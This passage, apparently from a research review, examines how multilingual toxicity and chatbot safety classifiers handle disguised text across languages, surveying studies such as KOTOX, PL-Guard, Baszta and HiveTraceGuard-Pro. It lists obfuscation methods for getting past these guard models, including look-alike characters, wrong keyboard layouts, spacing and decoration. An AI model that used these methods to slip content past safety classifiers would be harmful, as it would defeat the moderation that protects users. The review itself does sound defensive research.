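A multilingual model learns from ordinary text and labelled examples, and most languages have less of both than English does. Glavaš and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary text by training XLM-R to fill in missing words in 200,000 more Turkish sentences, which had no toxicity labels. The extra text raised the score of a model trained on English Wikipedia comments from 48.8 to 65.2 on Turkish ones. Choosing sentences with abusive words instead of random ones raised it only to 65.3. Much of the apparent distance between English and Turkish evidently came from a shortage of Turkish text.

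Bokaei and colleagues' grid suggests that the number of labelled examples matters too. Training on Indonesian gave 78 on Malay, while training on Malay gave only 63 on Indonesian. Similarity between the languages can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. The Indonesian dataset had 4,502 hateful training examples and the Malay one had 1,701. Likewise, training on Arabic gave 80 on Persian, while training on the much smaller Persian dataset gave 63 on Arabic.

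This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak correlation for dataset size, because Bokaei and colleagues measured only how different the two sizes were. A small training set paired with a large dataset in the test language gets the same value as the reverse, so the measure can't show whether small training sets transfer badly.

More data in a language doesn't guarantee a better classifier. In Nozza's experiment, the English-trained model scored 0.368 on English tweets about immigrants, while the Italian-trained model scored 0.635 on the same tweets. The English model relied on hashtags that researchers had used to collect the data.

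### Translating before classifying

An operator can avoid some of these difficulties by translating posts into English, which has more labelled data. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) compared this with classifying posts in their original language, across 17 languages. They scored both methods by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Their main comparison was with classifiers trained on a different dataset from the one used for testing, because operators often have no labelled data that matches their site.

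Translation improved toxicity detection in 13 of 16 languages. It raised the score from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in Turkish, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.89 in Arabic. In the seven languages that had a classifier trained on matching data, translation outperformed that classifier in only three.

Four of the 13 wins are doubtful. In Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, both methods scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank harmless posts above toxic ones. These four test sets come from the same dataset as the Hindi one, where both methods also scored below 0.5. Reversed labels could explain these scores. If the labels are reversed, correcting them would turn the four wins into losses.

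The comparison also slightly favours translation, because Bell and colleagues chose the best-scoring combination for each language and there were more combinations with translation. With a single fixed classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. It helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems, so it helps least in the languages that have the least labelled data.

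Some language models refuse to translate abusive posts, and the classifier would then receive a refusal instead of the post. Bell and colleagues reduced refusals by training a model further on translation. Machine translators can also choose the wrong meaning of an abusive word. When Glavaš and colleagues put a list of abusive words through Google Translate, it translated "fool" into German as the verb "to deceive".

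Disguised spelling adds another uncertainty. A translator given the Spanish "qué idoita" might correct the misspelling and produce "what an idiot". It might copy "idoita" unchanged, leaving the English classifier with an unfamiliar word. Or it might substitute a harmless word, removing the insult before the text reaches the classifier. Bhandari and Chen found that attacks lost their effect after translation into another language and back, which suggests that translators remove many small changes, but not that the insult survives.

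Bell and colleagues mention deliberate disguise as a difficulty but don't measure its effect. Their results show that translation often improves detection on posts as people wrote them, but they don't show whether it protects against evasion.

### What platforms publish

The largest platforms have far more data than researchers do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish moderation reports twice a year, including indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation in each official EU language. Even complete figures would leave out Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish, which aren't official EU languages.

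According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 923,388 posts and other items in the EU for hateful conduct in the first half of 2025, 49% of them automatically. It also removed 1,355,744 items for bullying and harassment, 15% of them automatically. These percentages measure how much of the removal was automated, not how often the software was right. An error rate based only on removed posts would also be incomplete, because it would leave out abuse that the software missed, including every successful evasion.

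Tonneau and colleagues complained in 2024 that platform reports omitted detailed performance figures or presented them in potentially misleading ways. The EU has since introduced standard templates, and the first reports using them were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the new reports from eight large platforms and found consistency and completeness problems in all of them. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

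## How far a defence carries to another language

Operators would benefit if defences carried over, because disguised English insults are easy to produce in bulk. If training a multilingual classifier on them also helped it recognise disguised insults in other languages, one round of adversarial training could protect dozens of languages. Very little research has directly tested whether such training carries over.

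### What a proper test needs

To find out how much of an English defence reaches Spanish, developers would train three copies of the same multilingual encoder.

| Copy | Clean comments in training | Disguised comments in training | Score on disguised Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | English and Spanish | None | *U* |
| English-defended | English and Spanish | English | *E* |
| Spanish-defended | English and Spanish | Spanish | *T* |

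The three scores give the carry-over ratio, (*E* − *U*) / (*T* − *U*). Researchers need *E* to measure carry-over and *T* to distinguish poor carry-over from a disguise that is hard to defend against in any language.

The test needs harmless disguised comments as well as toxic ones, and the undefended copy needs training on extra clean comments in place of the disguised ones. Each kind of disguise also needs its own score, because an average would hide differences between them. A classifier that has learned to ignore zero-width spaces in English may well ignore them in Spanish, but what it has learned about English spelling is less likely to help with Korean syllable blocks.

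No published study of toxicity classifiers seems to have trained all three copies. The available evidence comes from partial versions of this experiment or from other tasks.

### A near match in machine translation

The closest design is in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* The researchers trained one model to translate French, German, Spanish and Italian talks into English. To train a second version, they misspelt some of the French training sentences by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters in about a tenth of the words, and left the other languages unchanged. They then misspelt the test sentences in all four languages. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

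| Source language | Clean text | Misspelt text, normal training | Misspelt text, trained on misspelt French | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.9 | 24.2 | 37.9 | 77% |
| German | 36.5 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 19% |
| Spanish | 42.2 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 24% |
| Italian | 39.2 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 25% |

A rough estimate of carry-over assumes that training on misspelt text in each language would recover 77% of that language's loss, as it did for French. On that assumption, carry-over from French was about 0.24 for German and about 0.3 for Spanish and Italian. The defence therefore helped in all three languages, but most of its benefit did not carry over.

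The researchers repeated the experiment with Japanese, Arabic and Chinese alongside French. The defence recovered 27% of the loss in Arabic, slightly more than it had in German, even though Arabic uses a different script. Misspellings had lowered the Japanese score by only 2.0 points and the Chinese score by only 0.8, so the small gains in those languages mean little. The researchers conclude that robustness to character changes carries over more readily between related languages, and robustness to word changes more readily between distant ones. The Arabic result casts doubt on the claim about character changes.

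They also found that the carry-over depended on the languages sharing an encoder. When each source language had its own, training on misspelt French changed the scores for misspelt German, Spanish and Italian by no more than 0.3 points in either direction. A multilingual toxicity classifier does share its encoder between languages. But the size of the effect could easily be different for deliberately disguised insults, because these misspellings were random and a translator has to deal with every word, while a classifier only has to produce one label.

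### Disguised Korean

Most toxicity studies have trained and tested classifiers in a single language. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces KOTOX, a dataset built from pairs of Korean sentences, one toxic and one neutral version of the same message. Annotators kept 2,294 of 7,555 existing pairs. A program then made three disguised versions of each pair, applying the same kinds of disguise to both sentences, so a classifier can't do well on KOTOX by flagging every sentence that looks odd.

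Linguists worked out the rules from disguised text that Koreans had posted on sites such as Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com. The rules fall into five kinds. The last column of the table gives the error rate of HateBERT, an encoder built for English, after training on disguised Korean.

| Disguise works by | What changes | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Letters within a syllable block, with similar pronunciation | 여러분 → 열어분 ("everyone") | 27% |
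| Appearance | Characters, for others that look similar | 멍멍이 → 댕댕이 ("doggy") | 29% |
| Another script or language | Korean words in Latin letters, or foreign words in Korean ones | 공부 → Gongbu ("study") | 29% |
| Order and spacing | The order of syllables, or the spaces | 외국여행 → 외여국행 ("trip abroad") | 35% |
| Decoration | Symbols and emoji around the words | 호갱 → 《호갱》≥ㅅ≤ ("sucker") | 36% |

Every disguised text combines two, three or four kinds of disguise, so the error rate for each kind partly reflects the others, and the real differences between kinds may be larger than the measured ones.

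The next table shows F1 scores out of 100 for HateBERT and for a version of XLM-R already trained on toxicity data in several languages.

| Further training | HateBERT, clean | HateBERT, disguised | XLM-R, clean | XLM-R, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.56 | 36.28 | 79.28 | 56.80 |
| Clean Korean | 76.69 | 65.88 | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| Disguised Korean | 77.19 | 71.65 | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| Both | 78.44 | 71.32 | 96.16 | 88.13 |

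Training XLM-R on clean Korean made it excellent on clean Korean but slightly worse on disguised Korean, where it scored little better than guessing. Evidently, neither multilingual pretraining nor earlier toxicity training in other languages made it robust. Training on disguised Korean recovered 87% of the score lost to disguise without lowering the clean score. This is close to a best case because the same program disguised both the training and test texts.

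A third model's score on disguised text rose from 69.98 after training on clean text to 84.97 after training on disguised text. Lee and colleagues label it an English RoBERTa, but they link to a multilingual model based on XLM-R. If the link is right, two multilingual models with the same clean training differed by 16 points on disguised text, so the lower score, 53.66, shouldn't be taken as typical of multilingual encoders.

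KOTOX thus provides *U* and *T* for Korean, with an unusually wide gap between them, but it does not include a model defended in another language. If XLM-R were trained on clean Korean and disguised English and scored about 72 on the disguised test, carry-over would be 0.5. According to the KOTOX paper, four of the five kinds of disguise depend on features of Korean or its script, and only decoration is independent of language. Training on disguised English would presumably help most with decoration, which is also where HateBERT still made the most errors.

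People can read these disguises. Three native speakers restored 500 disguised neutral sentences and scored 82 out of 100 on a measure of matching character sequences. GPT-4.1 scored 53 on the full test after seeing five examples, and the smaller model Qwen2.5 scored 36 after training on KOTOX. That training also raised Qwen2.5's score on 144 real disguised reviews from 11 to 22, compared with a rise from 15 to 36 on the artificial disguises. About half the gain therefore carried over to real disguises in the same language. For two other models, the share was roughly 0.6 and 0.9. These figures measure the restoring of text rather than the detection of abuse.

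### Robustness that models pick up by themselves

The robustness that large language models pick up from misspelt text in ordinary training does not seem to spread freely between languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 models with typing errors based on each language's keyboard layout. The models coped better in languages that have plenty of data and use the Latin alphabet. Larger models did better on clean text but weren't consistently more robust.

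Bangla shows the same imbalance on derogatory language. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), extra spaces lowered models' comprehension of Bangla from 89.06% to 76.23%, and with the spaces added, the models did 11.32 points better in English than in Bangla. The models also produced derogatory Bangla words less often when the input contained extra spaces, but many did so because they failed to understand the input and produced nonsense or broken answers, rather than because they were more cautious.

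Both results are only weak evidence against defences carrying over automatically to other languages. A model that encounters misspelt English by chance may learn only about English words, whereas deliberate training on disguised text could teach it something more general.

### Polish encoders and translated data

A model built for one language may also resist disguises in that language better than a multilingual model does. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Polish with 900 texts, 200 of them safe. The texts are questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers, and the unsafe ones range from hate to advice on crime, so the task is broader than toxicity detection.

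For a second version of the test, a program made 1 to 20 random changes to each text, such as typing errors, missing letters or accents, and scanning errors. Some of these changes evidently affect many letters at once, because the average text ended up about 54 single-letter edits from the original. The table gives macro F1 for telling safe text from unsafe.

| Model | Training data | Clean | Perturbed | Gap |
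|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, a Polish encoder | Polish | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.014 |
| HerBERT | Polish and 8,029 translated texts | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.030 |
| HerBERT | Polish and 143,526 translated texts | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.056 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Polish | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.107 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Polish and 143,526 translated texts | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.124 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Its own data in 17 languages | 0.924 | 0.882 | 0.042 |

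HerBERT lost the least, even though it is far smaller than Llama Guard. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the ready-made multilingual models, lost three times as much as HerBERT trained on Polish alone. But the models differ in design as well as language, and HerBERT was trained on texts collected in the same way as the test texts.

Adding Polish translations of texts from English safety datasets raised HerBERT's clean score slightly and lowered its perturbed score, while both of Llama Guard's scores rose. HerBERT may have come to rely on exact spellings, because machine translations are tidier than text people write and outnumbered the original Polish examples by 22 to 1. With only 200 safe texts, a difference of a point or two could be chance, but the fall in HerBERT's perturbed score from 0.913 to 0.879 is probably real. An operator who compared only clean scores would have chosen the least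 robust version of HerBERT.

*destroR*, by contrast, found that pretraining specialised for Bangla did not make models robust to word replacement. Both results can be right, because the changes in PL-Guard are random and affect only characters, but they rule out a general rule that a native encoder is safer. A native encoder can also be of little use in other languages. After training on all the data, HerBERT scored 0.638 on an English translation of the clean test.

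Singapore's *LionGuard 2* combines a multilingual encoder with local training data. Random character changes to Singlish comments lowered its F1 score only from 87.1 to 85.6, while the score of OpenAI's moderation model fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The previous LionGuard's score rose from 58.4 to 64.2, possibly because it began flagging anything that looked strange. This test covered only Singlish, so it doesn't show whether LionGuard 2 is as robust in its other languages.

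None of these models was trained on disguised text in one language and then tested in another. Their results help explain where robustness comes from, but they can't be used to measure how far a defence carries over to another language.

### Rules that carry over, and rules that don't

A normaliser follows fixed rules, so developers can copy it into another language without training anything. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, includes one that replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, closes up spaced-out words, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. Six kinds of disguise lowered the classifier's average macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and the normaliser restored 6.9 of those 9 points. It undid the look-alikes completely. Baszta's developers point out that it reverses changes they made themselves, so an attacker using other look-alikes would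 do better.

Hardly any of these rules are specific to Polish, and most would work equally well on English or Spanish. But on Russian posts, the look-alike rule would replace ordinary Cyrillic letters and corrupt nearly every word. A multilingual service would need to identify the language first, or apply this rule only to words that mix alphabets.

The normaliser does not restore missing accents, because doing so requires knowledge of Polish. "Sad" means "orchard", but it may also be "sąd" ("court") typed without its accent. *Baszta* reports that the classifier already coped with missing accents, which were included in its training.

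### Training on English errors

*Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing whether a defence carries over to another language, though not for toxicity. Its tasks included identifying the purpose of a request, such as booking a flight, and extracting its details, such as the date. The errors were ones that Wikipedia editors had corrected, so they were accidental. The models are old, but few later studies have compared English-only and multilingual training in this way.

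Language experts found misspellings and typing errors in many languages, but some other errors in only one. Only in Chinese did writers pick a different character with the same sound, and only in Japanese did they convert text into the wrong kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. In Turkish, writers replaced letters such as "ç" with "c". The team expected training on English errors to help more with languages that share those errors than with others.

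The main tests didn't cover the hardest cases, Chinese and Japanese. The team included a language only if experts judged at least 95% of its altered sentences realistic or moderately realistic. The share was 86.2% for Chinese and 92.3% for Japanese.

All the models learned the tasks from English examples alone. One defence added artificial errors to those examples. Another, called robust contrastive pretraining, exposed XLM-R to real errors in many languages before it learned any task. It used pairs of sentences, one before correction and one after, and trained the encoder to minimise

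−log [ exp(sim(*c*, *n*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*c*, *k*)/τ) ]

where *c* and *n* are the vectors for the corrected and uncorrected sentence, sim measures their similarity, and *k* runs over the other sentences in the batch, including *n*. The constant τ controls how sharply the formula separates similar from dissimilar sentences. The value is low when the two versions of a sentence have similar vectors and unrelated sentences don't.

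The table shows scores on text with errors, averaged over English and three or four other languages.

| Task | No defence | English errors | Multilingual pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of travel requests | 89.65 | 91.26 | 93.80 | 94.57 |
| Details of travel requests | 62.30 | 74.62 | 67.45 | 80.68 |
| Purpose of assistant commands | 90.46 | 91.60 | 93.79 | 94.53 |
| Details of assistant commands | 61.63 | 66.44 | 67.69 | 70.20 |

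Identifying a request's purpose is more like toxicity detection than extracting its details is, because it gives one label to a whole text. On that task, English errors brought a little over a third of the gain from multilingual pretraining. On extracting the details of travel requests, they brought more than twice as much.

For travel details, training on English errors also helped in other languages. The averages include English, but English alone can't account for all of the average gain. It already scored 82.2 with errors and no defence, so even a perfect English score would leave an average gain of at least 8 points in German, Spanish, French and Hindi.

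It is less clear that training on English errors made the model more robust in the target languages. With both defences, the score for identifying the purpose of travel requests rose by 4.92 points on text with errors and by 4.64 on clean text, so nearly all of the gain was general improvement. Without the defences, errors had lowered that score by only about a point. For identifying travel details, the gap between clean text and text with errors did narrow, from 9.2 points to 3.4. Cooper Stickland and colleagues give clean scores only for their best method, so their results don't show how much of the narrowing came from the English errors. They also didn't train a model on errors in each target language alone, which would have supplied *T*.

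Their results by language also show that a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean greater robustness. Without a defence, errors lowered XLM-R's score by 13.8 points on English travel details and only 4.7 on Hindi ones, but the Hindi score started at just 42.9.

### Why carry-over might work

There is a theoretical reason to expect some carry-over. Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, point out that a change of language affects an encoder in much the same way as an attack does. "What an idiot" and "qué idiota" have similar but not identical vectors. If δ is the difference between them, the classifier fails in Spanish when adding δ to the English vector changes its answer, which is how researchers define a successful attack on vectors. A classifier that tolerates small shifts in any direction should therefore work better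 in other languages. Adversarial training aims for that tolerance by finding the classifier *f* that minimises

sum over all (*x*, *y*) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(Enc(*x*) + δ), *y*)

where Enc(*x*) stands for the vectors of the English text *x*, *y* is its label, *L* is the error and ε is the largest shift the training allows. A gentler method, randomised smoothing, uses random shifts or English synonyms instead of the worst possible shift.

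Huang and colleagues trained mBERT on English using random shifts, synonyms or adversarial training, then tested it on clean text in other languages. Random shifts raised average accuracy at recognising paraphrases from 83.4% to 85.5%. Synonyms raised accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another from 66.0% to 67.6%. Adversarial training, the harshest method, helped less on the first task and not at all on the second. Gains tended to be larger for languages less like English. On paraphrases, training with synonyms added 4.1 points in Korean and 2.4 in German, while English didn't improve.

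That is good evidence that robust training in English changes how a model handles other languages, usually for the better. The test texts had no added perturbations, so the results don't show whether the training also helps with disguised text in those languages. A disguised Spanish insult shifts the vector twice, once from English to Spanish and again from "idiota" to "idoita". Robust training in English covers it only if the two shifts together stay within the tolerated distance, and a misspelling that breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces can cause a large shift.

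*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defence that changes a chatbot's internal vectors can stop jailbreaks not used in training, but those attacks transferred between models rather than between languages.

### Disguises that exist only in Russian

Some disguises have no English counterpart, so a defence has to learn them in the language concerned. Russians sometimes type with their keyboard set to English by mistake, which turns "привет" ("hello") into "ghbdtn". Anyone can do this on purpose to disguise a word, and a reader can decode the word by looking at the keys.

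Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained a small language model on Russian and English to screen chatbot inputs and outputs. They applied eight disguises to the training texts, including the wrong keyboard layout, Latin spellings of Russian words, random capitals and inserted symbols. They disguised both harmful and harmless texts and, where they could, paired the two by subject, for example drugs with pharmacology.

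The main test uses 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian, each disguised in eight ways. Five of the disguises also appeared in training. The developers wrote the test and used it during development, so the results probably overstate how well their model performs.

| Model | Size (billion parameters) | Harmful missed, clean | Harmful missed, disguised | Harmless flagged, clean | Harmless flagged, disguised |
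|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest disguised harmful requests of these five models, but most of its advantage was already present on undisguised text. Disguise raised its miss rate by 8 percentage points and that of both Qwen3Guard models by 7. It also flagged far more harmless disguised requests than the larger models did. Part of the increase in its false alarms under disguise comes from the test, because the undisguised set includes many easier requests. On the 450 harmless requests that have disguised versions, its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 14%.

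The larger Qwen3Guard had a similar miss rate and fewer than half the false alarms. This could be because a big multilingual model transfers robustness to Russian from other languages, or because Qwen3Guard's training data included disguised Russian, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

Small details of a disguise can matter even within one language. An earlier version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on text that imitated typing in the wrong keyboard layout. The training program turned five Russian letters into punctuation marks, as a real keyboard does, but the test program left them unchanged. The model missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this disguise. After the developers made the two programs match and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. They changed other things at the same time, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference. Still, if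 a difference in five letters can weaken a defence this much, a defence learned in English is unlikely to cover disguises that depend on a Russian keyboard.

The final model missed 30.7% of harmful requests after an informal rewrite, a type of change not included in its training. The developers tried six more rounds of data and one change to the training objective, but versions that caught more disguised harmful requests also tended to flag more disguised harmless ones. They used only a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so they can't tell whether a larger one would avoid this trade-off.
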